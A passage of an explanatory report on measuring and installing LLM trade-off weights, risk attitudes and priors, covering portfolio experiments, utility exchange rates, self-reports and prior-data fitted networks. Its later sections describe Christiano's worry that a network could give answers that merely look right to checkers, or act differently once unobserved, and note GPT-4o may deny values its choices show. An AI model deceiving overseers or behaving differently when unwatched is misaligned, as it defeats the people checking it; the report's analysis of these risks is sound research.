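Economists use the same formula to describe people's choices. In their version, each option has a utility, a random shock raises or lowers it, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token is exactly equivalent to this process, with the logits as the utilities and the temperature as the size of the shocks. An economist has to infer a person's utilities from her choices, but an investigator can read the logits directly if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

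This equivalence is algebraic, so it holds for every token a model writes. By the same proof, "Paris" has a higher utility than "Rome" after a question about the capital of France. Calling logits utilities is informative only if the logits depend on the content of the options in a stable way, which requires separate tests.

Many models favour whichever option comes first, so Buchanan and Foster show each pair of portfolios in both orders and average out the effect. For Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, they estimate an average bonus of about 1.38 for the first option. Suppose a portfolio's content alone gives it a lead of 0.87. It then leads by 2.25 when it comes first and trails by 0.51 when it comes second, so the model usually picks the first option in both cases. Averaging 2.25 and −0.51 recovers the 0.87 lead due to content.

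### Estimating risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The term in brackets is the expected square of the return, and β measures how heavily the model penalises it. A positive β means the model is risk-averse, a β of zero means that only the expected return matters, and a negative β means the model is risk-seeking.

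One portfolio has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another has an expected return of 14% with a standard deviation of 40%. The second portfolio's expected return is 4 points higher, but its expected squared return is 1,796 instead of 1,000. The two are equally good when β is 4/796, or about 0.0050.

| | 10% return, 30% deviation | 14% return, 40% deviation |
|---|---|---|
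| V at β = 0.0031 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| V at β = 0.0050 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| V at β = 0.0114 | −1.4 | −6.5 |

Of the twelve models, Qwen 3 8B is the least risk-averse (β = 0.0031) and prefers the second portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B is the most risk-averse (β = 0.0114) and prefers the first.

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster fit the equation

logit gap = κ × (difference in μ − β × difference in σ² + μ²)

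where κ converts value into logits. They used 680 pairs of portfolios for the open models, chosen so that return and risk varied separately and neither portfolio was better on both. For Qwen 3 8B, an extra point of expected return raised the logit by 0.31, while an extra 100 units of expected square lowered it by 0.095. Dividing the second effect per unit, 0.00095, by the first gives 0.0031. The companies behind closed models such as GPT-4o hide the logits, so for those Buchanan and Foster asked each of 400 questions 20 times in each order and fitted the same formula to the answers.

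Predicting a model's choices requires κ as well as β. In the example, Ministral's favourite option leads by about 5 units of value, with a κ of 0.10, while Qwen 3 8B's leads by only 1.6 units, with a κ of 0.31. So at a temperature of 1, with position bias removed, each model would choose its favourite about 62% of the time.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, but some look too large to reflect a sensible attitude to money. Qwen 3 8B's β implies that it would swap the 10% portfolio for a certain return of about 7%, as many cautious investors might. Ministral's β implies that it would accept a certain loss of 1.3% instead of the same portfolio. This result extrapolates beyond the data, because no portfolio in the experiment had a deviation below 10%, but it gives reason to question whether the formula describes a preference at all.

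### Six tests of consistency

A utility function makes sense only if the choices satisfy certain axioms, and Buchanan and Foster tested six. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model preferred it. Every model also passed a continuity test, in which a portfolio's score passed through the point of indifference as the portfolio gradually changed from worse to better than another. Most models put nearly all their probability on the permitted answers, though Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of it on other tokens. The table gives scores for the three remaining tests, where 1 is perfect.

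| Model | β | Treats identical portfolios alike | Avoids cycles | Ignores a dominated option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
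| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A trading partner could exploit a cycle by charging the model a small fee for each swap and leading it back to where it began. Cycles were rare except in Claude 4.5 Haiku.

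The last column measures how stable the odds between two portfolios are when a third is added that is worse than both, such as one with an 8% return and a 45% deviation. Nobody should want the third portfolio, so adding it should leave the odds between the first two unchanged, but they changed in every model. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 means they shifted by a factor of 1.2. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore influence a model's choice by adding a bad one.

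These scores make decisive models look worse than they are, because the same change in value moves the odds further when κ is large. Dividing a score by κ roughly estimates the change in value, which is about 1.8 points of expected return for Gemma 4 and about 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. By that measure, Llama's preferences moved more than Gemma's, even though Llama has the best score in the column and Gemma has the worst.

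Position bias can change the same choices that depend on a model's attitude to risk. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position decided 14% of the open models' choices when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good. It decided none of the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. These results contradict their main text, where they say that position bias does no economic harm because it takes over only when the two portfolios are identical.

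All twelve models are older than the current frontier models, and in these tests they answered without reasoning first. The results may not apply to newer models that reason before they choose.

### How the wording changes β

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the seven open models with two other prompts. One listed the portfolios in a compact format, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" instead of "choose". They also let four of the models reason before answering.

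| Model | Main prompt | Compact prompt | Neutral prompt | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | |

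Ministral is the most risk-averse model only under the main prompt. Under either alternative prompt, its β falls below 0.0050 and it prefers the 14% portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to nearly indifferent to risk when the same numbers appear in a compact list. The standard errors, such as Ministral's 0.0003, don't capture this sensitivity to the prompt because each measures only how well the formula fits the answers to one prompt.

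Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B were much steadier across wordings, so the estimates aren't arbitrary. But for Llama 3.1 8B, β differed more between two wordings than it did between the lowest and highest models under the main prompt, which differed by a factor of nearly four, so a β estimated from one prompt describes the model together with that prompt.

The choice of portfolios mattered less, since the estimates of β hardly changed when Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs at random. Ministral's moved from 0.0114 to 0.0100. With random pairs, the formula explained 48–71% of the variation in the logit gaps instead of 89–98%, because these pairs include fewer extreme contrasts. The position bias grew with reasoning in all four models that used it, and in Qwen 3 8B the bias switched from the first option to the second.

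### Exchange rates between lives

The portfolio experiment has two attributes and one trade-off. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated utilities for almost anything that fits in a sentence, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, again allowing only A or B. They asked in both orders, usually ten times each. Their formula gives each outcome an average utility m and a spread s:

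P(x over y) = Φ( (m(x) − m(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and the largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of triples.

To find trade-off weights, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of each good and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate gives the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's. Its own wellbeing also had higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have coherent and sometimes alarming values, which their ordinary answers don't reveal.

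The logarithm can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises utility by only 0.5, and that the utility curves for two countries are also 0.5 apart. The exchange rate is then ten to one. But if each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses to save one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 64% of the time, and ten lives over one in the same country equally often. It does favour one country, but the rate is high mostly because the model responds weakly to the number of lives saved. A published exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the slope of the utility curve.

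The prompt's question about the "implied state of the world" adds another ambiguity. A model may infer details of an outcome that the sentence doesn't state, such as how badly off the people in each country are. Its choice would then reflect beliefs as well as values. The same problem arises in Savage's theorem when the worth of a prize depends on the state of the world.

### The dispute over prompts and formats

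Critics often object that such figures depend on how the investigator asks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which models' choices varied with the order of the options, the elicitation method, the assigned persona, the reasoning setting and the presentation of the task. The shifts in β between prompts are another example.

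Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this and repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with varied prompts. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across versions.

That is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are. When outcomes range from asteroid strikes to kayaks, the rankings will correlate even if similar outcomes change places. In the example above, a new wording that shifted one country's curve by 0.25 would hardly affect a correlation over hundreds of outcomes, but it would change the exchange rate by a factor of about three.

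Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks A whichever order the options are in is expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. When they counted such cases as a 50–50 preference, the utilities they estimated predicted the model's other choices much better. The portfolio results partly fit this view, since position never decided the clear cases but often decided the close ones.

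But a fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same pattern, and some of the apparent indifference would then be false. Suppose the first option gets a bonus of 5 logits and the model prefers x to y by 1 logit. It picks x 99.8% of the time when x comes first and 1.8% when x comes second, an average of 51%. Without the bonus, it would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the answers hides this preference, whereas averaging the logits, as Buchanan and Foster do for open models, preserves it. We therefore can't tell from improved predictions after averaging whether the model was indifferent or biased toward the first option.

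The other reply to the critics is that the utilities predict behaviour outside forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities play some part in ordinary answers, but it doesn't show that a model would sacrifice ten lives for one if it had to allocate medicine.

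### Preferences or mistakes?

A chooser can also go against its own preference by mistake. Abels and colleagues try to estimate preferences and mistakes together, from three games in which a model's own interest conflicts with other goals. In one, a public goods game, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common pot.

Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner, who copies in round two whatever she did in round one. If she contributes a token in round one, she loses 0.4 immediately and gains 0.8 in round two. A selfish agent therefore contributes in round one if it plans ahead, but keeps its token if it considers only the current round.

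An investigator who assumes perfect planning would misread the second agent. Over the two rounds, a contribution leaves both players 0.4 better off, so a good planner should contribute no matter how much it cares about its partner. The investigator would have to attribute the refusal to another motive. In versions of the game where contributions harm the environment, she might conclude that the agent refuses because it cares about the environment, when it is actually short-sighted.

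Abels and colleagues give each agent weights on money, inequality and the environment, plus a share that says how much of the money weight goes to the partner's earnings. Five more parameters describe how the agent turns these preferences into choices:

- how reliably it picks the action it rates highest;
- how much it discounts later rounds;
- how often it considers only the current round;
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action;
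- how often it picks at random.

An agent with twice the weights and half the reliability would make the same choices, so Abels and colleagues require the sizes of the three main weights to add up to 1. Other combinations of parameters can be hard to tell apart, because a low contribution may come from indifference to the partner or from poor planning. Their Bayesian method keeps every combination in proportion to how well it explains the choices, so its range for each weight includes the uncertainty about mistakes.

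Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, using 24 personas that specified what the model should care about. They also gave the models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five of their own design, broadly similar to the forced choices above. The preferences measured by these tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but a description fitted to one game had some predictive value in the other two. They suggest that weights inferred from play capture something that such tests may miss.

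This result also bears on the exchange rates, because a model can answer hundreds of isolated comparisons coherently and still weigh the same goods differently when it has to plan, respond to a partner and give something up itself. However, the inferred weights depend on which mistakes the researchers chose to consider. Abels and colleagues could assume that the model knew the partner's rule because it was in the prompt. In most real interactions, a wrong belief about the other party could also explain the same behaviour.

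### Weights for a hospital

Hospital managers need trade-off weights because an optimisation program can't balance shorter waits against lower costs until someone specifies how much each is worth. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, examined whether language models could supply these weights. The planners in their study are Qwen3.5 models playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager, so the results don't measure the preferences of real staff.

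In one part of the study, the models chose between two ways of running an emergency department, each described by its average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Boresta and colleagues fitted a choice formula with terms for waiting time, opening hours and which option came first. The ratio of the first two gives the trade-off weight, which is the number of minutes of waiting that an extra opening hour is worth.

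Boresta and colleagues then predicted choices on new pairs. If a model weighs the two outcomes, a formula that includes them should predict its choices better than one that uses presentation order alone. They found evidence of this in only two of the six combinations of model and role, and little sign of a weight to recover in the other four.

Dividing the two estimates still gives a number in such cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that each opening hour lowers an option's score by 0.10 and each minute of waiting lowers it by 0.05, give or take 0.04. The central estimate is that an opening hour is worth two minutes of waiting, but the data are compatible with anything from about one minute to ten. The risk-aversion estimate is also a ratio, but there the effect of the expected return was large and precisely estimated by comparison.

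To find out whether the uncertainty matters, Boresta and colleagues compared two ways of using the weights. One picks the option that scores best under the average weights. The other picks the option with the best worst-case score across the range of plausible weights. In the emergency department, the two methods led to different configurations in five of six comparisons, so a manager who used only the average would usually not have known that her plan depended on that choice.

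### Installing chosen weights

Because trade-off weights are hard to infer, a developer might prefer to set them. Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They chose a β, calculated the logit gap it implied for each pair of portfolios, and trained Llama 3.1 8B until its gaps matched. They then estimated β again from pairs the model had not seen in training. The last column below shows what their estimates imply for the earlier example, at a temperature of 1 and without position bias.

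| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Target β | Estimated β | Chance of choosing the 14% portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.0091 | 47% |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 98% |
| Moderately risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 57% |

The estimates are very close to the targets, and the differences have no practical importance. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their published standard errors put both targets outside those intervals. The first estimate is more than four standard errors from its target and the second is about three and a half. A more important limitation is that both targets lie below the model's original β under the main prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can make a model more cautious than it was.

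The fine-tuned models did better than the original on some of the consistency tests and worse on others. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.99 for treating identical portfolios alike, compared with 0.84 for the original. The nearly neutral version's score for ignoring a dominated option rose from 0.92 to 0.95, but its continuity score fell from 1.00 to 0.93. The moderately risk-averse version's score on the dominated option fell to 0.80, and its score for avoiding cycles fell from 0.99 to 0.96. The improvements were partly by design, because Buchanan and Foster trained the models on the same kinds of question, with penalties for favouring a position and for changing the odds when a dominated option appeared. Earlier versions trained without these penalties reached the right β but scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the dominated option, so training on a trade-off doesn't by itself make a model's choices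 independent of which other options are offered.

We also don't know how widely an installed β applies. The new pairs used the same format as the training pairs, and Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to one-token choices between portfolios. The original Llama's β fell almost to zero when the prompt changed to a compact list. A bank would want to know whether the installed value survives that change, and whether it also governs advice on insurance or a mortgage.

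Mazeika and colleagues changed a much broader set of values in the same model. For each question, they had another language model play six American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match how these simulated citizens voted. On new forced-choice questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, however, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before the training, so most of its open answers still didn't follow from its new values.

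### Asking a model for its weights

Asking a model for its trade-off weights is simple, but its answers may not match its choices. Mazeika and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's, although its choices imply that it does. The mismatch could be due to concealment or ignorance. The model could also have no settled ranking, so that the direct question and the forced choice produce different answers.

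Boresta and colleagues asked about trade-offs directly in another part of their study, on outpatient clinic appointments. Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, acting as intake worker, doctor and scheduler, rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. Dividing each rating by the total turns it into a weight, so ratings of 8, 4 and 6 become 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33. The ratings varied with the clinic's circumstances and between roles, unlike most of the emergency department choices.

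The differences between roles also sometimes disappeared or reversed when the three agents saw one another's scores and revised their own over three rounds. Plain averaging, which moved every score 35% of the way to the group mean in each round, shrank the differences without removing or reversing them, so the agents' discussion did more than bring their scores closer together. If each agent had been reporting a fixed weight that guided its decisions, seeing the others' scores shouldn't have made the doctor agent give overtime less weight than the intake worker did.

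Neither study can show whether the reported weights were accurate, because the models' actual weights were unknown. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by generating random weights for the attributes of many kinds of choice, such as natural light and quiet surroundings for a flat, and fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on decisions that followed them. They then asked the models how much each attribute counted. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't get them right by describing what a typical buyer wants.

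The models' reports tracked the weights that Plunkett and colleagues had installed. Further training on giving such reports made them more accurate, even for choices where no weights had been installed. This is the best evidence in favour of asking models about their weights. In the prediction tasks described earlier, by contrast, GPT-3.5-turbo reported one prior and used another.

A model could arrive at an accurate report in several ways. It might have access to whatever produces its decisions, or it might simulate a few choices between flats and describe the pattern, as an outside observer could. Either kind of report would help someone predict the next decision, but only the first would show a rejected loan applicant what led to the decision in her case. A correlation between reported and installed weights doesn't distinguish between the two.

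A model's report of its trade-off weights is also harder to check when nobody has installed those weights. An investigator then has to compare the report with weights inferred from the model's choices, which may change with the prompt. If Llama 3.1 8B reported a strong dislike of risk, the report would look accurate when compared with its choices under the main prompt but false under the compact prompt.

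## Choosing the prior before training

Buchanan and Foster installed a chosen attitude to risk by training a model until its choices matched a formula. A developer can also install a prior by generating the training data from it. There is then no need to recover the prior from the finished network, although someone still has to check that the network uses it.

### Writing a prior as a program

In 2021, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the prior-data fitted network (PFN), which makes predictions about tables of data, such as medical records. The designers write a program that invents datasets, and this program is the prior. At each training step, the program draws a random rule linking a table's columns to an outcome, generates some rows by that rule, and holds back the outcome of one extra row. The network receives all the rows and outputs a probability for each possible value of the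 missing outcome. It is trained to minimize the log loss from the coin experiments on the held-back outcome.

As with the coins, the Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible average penalty. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's average penalty exceeds this minimum by exactly the average KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the network's. After training, a user enters real records as the complete rows, and the network predicts the missing outcome in a single pass.

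Suppose the only column records whether a patient exercises. In half of the invented datasets, exercise makes no difference and every patient has a 50% chance of recovery. In the other half, patients who exercise have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. A user enters two patients who exercised and recovered. Their recoveries are 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times as likely if exercise matters as if it doesn't, so the probability that it matters rises from 50% to 76%. The predicted chance of recovery for the next patient who exercises is then 81%. The table shows how the prediction changes if the designers make exercise matter in only 10% of the datasets.

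| Invented datasets in which exercise matters | Prediction after 2 recoveries | Prediction after 10 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 90% |
| 10% | 61% | 89% |

With two patients, the designers' choice moves the prediction by 20 points. With ten, it hardly matters.

The programs behind current PFNs are far richer, with random causal structures and correlated columns of mixed types. Hülskamp and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact Bayesian prediction under these priors. A designer can therefore choose a prior without knowing what it implies for a given table, and the practical way to find out is to train a network on it.

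### Changing the prior after training

Training fixes a PFN's prior, so a hospital that knows more about its patients than the designers did would have to train another network. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) makes the prior an input instead. Its Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE) works with named latents, which are hidden quantities such as the share of a clinic's patients who are sick. The user divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and gives each a probability. The network receives this histogram along with the data.

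To make the network treat the histogram as a prior, the training program first draws a prior at random from a broad family, then draws the latent's value from that prior and generates data from the value. The network receives the histogram and part of the data, and has to predict the rest of the data or the latent itself, again under the log loss. Because the value came from the prior in the histogram, a network that ignored or misread the histogram would have a higher loss.

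The user can set priors only for latents that the designers named before training. She has to set each prior separately, so she can't specify, for example, that clinics with many sick patients also tend to have less reliable tests.

Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, adapt a network that never saw alternative priors in training. Their method uses the fact that a change of prior multiplies the posterior by a known ratio:

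new posterior ∝ (new prior / training prior) × old posterior

The two treatment policies from the start of the report illustrate this. Policy B has a prior of 50%, and a test result with L = 4 raises it to 80%. Policy A has a prior of 10%, and we can calculate its posterior from Policy B's without using the likelihoods. We multiply the 80% for "sick" by 0.1/0.5 and the 20% for "healthy" by 0.9/0.5, which gives 0.16 and 0.36. Policy A's posterior is 0.16 divided by the sum of the two, or 31%.

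This calculation takes one line when there are two possibilities, but scientists often want to infer many continuous quantities at once, such as the parameters of an epidemic model. PriorGuide works with diffusion models, which generate a sample from the posterior by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the method estimates the average ratio of new to old prior over the places where the sample might end up, and moves the sample slightly in the direction that increases this average. Calculating the average exactly takes too much computation, so Yang and colleagues approximate it, and the user can get a more accurate answer by using more computing time.

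The new prior has to favour values that were reasonably common in training. If the training prior gave a transmission rate no probability, the ratio is undefined there, and the network has never learned what data such a rate would produce. Within that limit, PriorGuide accepts priors that ACE's histograms can't express, including ones that link several quantities. Both methods let a user check whether a conclusion still holds under a different prior. Yang and colleagues give the example of pandemic forecasts, which may depend on assumptions about how a disease spreads.

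### How closely the networks match their prior

Early tests of PFNs used simple, low-dimensional data and small tables, and compared the networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow method that approximates a posterior by drawing many samples from it. MCMC performed worse than the network, so these tests couldn't measure the network's remaining error.

Hülskamp and colleagues built a harder test. They kept the part of a modern prior that generates realistic columns, but produced the outcomes with a small random neural network, for which a good MCMC approximation is possible. They trained a PFN on this prior from scratch and ran 24 MCMC chains on each test task. This time the MCMC reference was better, and the PFN came very close to it.

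The remaining gap depended on how often the training program had produced each size of dataset. The network deviated on small datasets when the program drew all sizes equally often, and on large ones when it drew small datasets more often. The training loss is an average, so errors on rare kinds of input add little to it.

The priors used in practice have no reference prediction to compare against, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks on the same prior, with different random seeds and different invented data, and compared them with each other. Networks that all matched the Bayesian prediction would agree. Disagreement fell quickly as the number of invented datasets grew to about 10,000. Beyond that, the share of cases in real datasets on which two small networks gave different top answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the networks six times larger lowered it from 7.5%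 to 5.9%.

Two networks trained with the same written prior can still give different answers, and an observer who has read the program can't predict which answer each will give. They seem to disagree mostly on inputs that are rare under the prior, where the training loss leaves the most room for inductive bias and random starting weights to affect the answer.

Averaging the networks' predictions helps. If one network gives the true outcome a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, their penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged prediction of 70% has a penalty of 0.36. With eight full-size networks, the averaged prediction beat a typical single network's on all 51 datasets in one benchmark. But averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they match the prior.

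A perfect match wouldn't guarantee good predictions either. Hülskamp and colleagues identify two sources of error besides imperfect training. Even an exact Bayesian can make errors when a table has too few rows to reveal the rule behind it, or when the prior fits the real world badly, as the two-coin network's prior did for a fair coin. How much error a badly fitting prior causes in current PFNs is still unknown.

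### When more data cannot outweigh the prior

In the exercise example, ten patients were enough to make the choice of prior almost irrelevant, but for some questions the prior matters however many patients there are. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) examines one class of these questions, where a hidden factor influences both who gets a treatment and how well they do. The data then confine the treatment's effect to a range, and where the estimate falls within that range depends entirely on the prior.

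The medical AI's choice for patients on a second drug has the same structure. The training record showed only that treatment 0 would cure between 20% and 80% of them and treatment 1 between 40% and 100%, because nobody knew how the drug would affect 60% of patients. Suppose one designer's prior is that either treatment cures half of that 60% on average. A network trained on it predicts recovery rates of 50% and 70% and recommends treatment 1. Another designer's prior is that treatment 0 cures three quarters of them on average and treatment 1 a quarter, so her network predicts 65% and 55% and recommends treatment 0. A million more records from the same setting would not change either recommendation.

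Such a network would also output a probability distribution for each recovery rate, and a user could easily mistake its shape for evidence. Javurek and colleagues therefore train their PFN to predict the two ends of the range, which data can determine. The rule drawn by the training program doesn't give these ends directly, so the program has to solve an optimisation problem for each training example. The user must also state how strong the hidden factor could be. If she rules it out, the range shrinks to a point. She still has to make an assumption that can't be checked against the data, but it is a named input rather than hidden in a program.

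### Why Christiano calls a network's prior "wrong"

Someone has to write the program that generates a PFN's random training datasets, and for many questions nobody could write one. Forecasting how a new technology will affect an economy, for example, draws on a lot of background knowledge that no one knows how to turn into random datasets. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed a way to use people's judgement about what is plausible without asking them to write it all down.

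People usually fit a network to past data and then apply it to new questions. Christiano points out that the network's inductive bias then acts as a strange prior, so its answers may differ from what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. The game agent that ran past its coins is an example.

He considers this a safety problem because some answers can't be checked. A network that has learned to answer checkable questions might answer the others truthfully, or it might give whatever answers would look right to the people checking. Both policies score equally well in training. The second may be simpler, since it only has to model what people can verify, so a network's inductive bias may favour it.

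His other concern is that, under a poor prior, training favors finding a better one inside the network. He illustrates this with a programming language in which each character must appear ten times in a row, so a program of 1,000 characters takes 10,000. An interpreter for a normal language might take 300 characters, or 3,000 with the repetition. The program can then be written in its normal 1,000 characters, for a total of 4,000. Similarly, under a poor prior, the shortest way to make a good prediction is to use a second system with its own prior.

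Christiano argues that, in a network, the second system might be an agent that reasons about the world and has goals. Many different goals would lead it to predict well as long as someone was checking, but once nobody could check, it might do something else, possibly catastrophic.

This argument relies on speculative assumptions, including that training behaves like a search for short programs and that the simplest good predictors have goals. The orbit predictor instead predicted well by fitting patterns that were useless for calculating forces. Christiano says it's unclear how serious either problem is in practice, but he thinks both are worth solving because a safe design shouldn't depend on unknown facts about future networks.

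### Searching for a text that people find plausible

If people could read all the past data and then answer a random sample of the new questions, a developer could train a network to imitate their answers and use it to answer the rest. The network would only have to generalise from some of the new questions to others like them, and any generalisation from past to future would come from human judgement. But the past data may contain billions of examples, too many for people to read.

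Christiano's solution is to compress what the data teach into a text z, such as a few pages of background claims, models and estimates. It works as follows:

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, before looking at the data.
2. They also predict individual past cases on the assumption that a given text is true.
3. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that a computer can evaluate many more texts.
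4. A search finds the text with the highest total of log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every past case x and its known outcome y.
5. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers.

The total in the fourth step is the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, both based on human judgements, so the search picks the text that is most probable under Bayes's rule. Nobody has to consider more than one case at a time.

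*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, by Beth Barnes, explains the method with photos of dogs. The labelled photos show huskies only on snow, but some of the unlabelled ones show them on grass. An ordinary network might learn to label any picture with a lot of white in its lower half as a husky. People would find that rule much less plausible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", so the search should prefer the description of the dog. A person who reads that description will recognise a husky on grass, and the final network learns from the person's labels.

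An example with invented numbers shows how much the human prior matters. Suppose people find the wolf text 1,000 times as plausible as the snow text, which gives the wolf text a lead of log 1,000, or 6.9. If people using either text give the correct label a probability of 95% on every photo, the lead never changes. But the snow text may fit slightly better, because white pixels are easier to judge than a wolfish look. If it achieves 97%, it gains 0.021 per photo, so it is still 4.8 behind after 100 photos but 13.9 ahead after 1,000.

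The human prior can therefore break a tie or outweigh a small difference in fit, but the larger the dataset, the larger the difference in plausibility must be. The search might avoid this outcome by finding a text that describes the dog and adds that most photographed huskies happen to be on snow. That text would fit well without misleading anyone about a husky on grass.

A breed guide would be enough for dogs, but Barnes intends the method for tasks where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to find in a few examples.

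### Can anyone check the text?

A text containing everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that words could convey what a network has learned about protein folding, for example. Searching through long texts is also hard, because the small continuous adjustments that improve a network's weights don't work on text. She suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate their proposals.

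Christiano would give people AI assistance to cope with the text's length. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts and passes these to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The text could then be as long as a library, provided an assistant or debater could find the passage that matters for the question.

This may work for answering a single question, but the method also needs a plausibility rating for the whole text. If a thousand claims are independent and each is 99% likely, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.004%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99%. A judge who sees a few claims at a time therefore has to know how they depend on one another. Even checking every pair isn't enough, because a debater could defend an impossible text by citing only pairs. Suppose exactly one of four equally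 likely possibilities, 1 to 4, is true. The claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are all true with a probability of 25%. The claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" can't all be true, although any two of them are true together with a probability of 25%, just as in the first set.

Barnes also considers replacing most of the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would judge whether the labels make sense. They would reject the explanation if a "snow detector" could set off the "husky detector" without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat. Christiano later came to think that z would have to look much like the weights of an ordinary trained network to compete with one. In this version, the method depends on people understanding a network's internal workings, which choosing a prior was meant to make unnecessary.

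### Does the imitator bring back the old prior?

A reader of Christiano's post objected that the final network, which imitates people, has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that this matters little when the questions in training and in use are drawn at random from the same pool, because enough training examples then determine the network's answers.

That holds only on average. Suppose a network learns from 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 more questions. If each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, the network has a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepts that these rare failures need a separate remedy, such as a deliberate search for inputs that trigger them. He also expects an image classifier trained this way to be as easy to fool with doctored images as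 existing ones.

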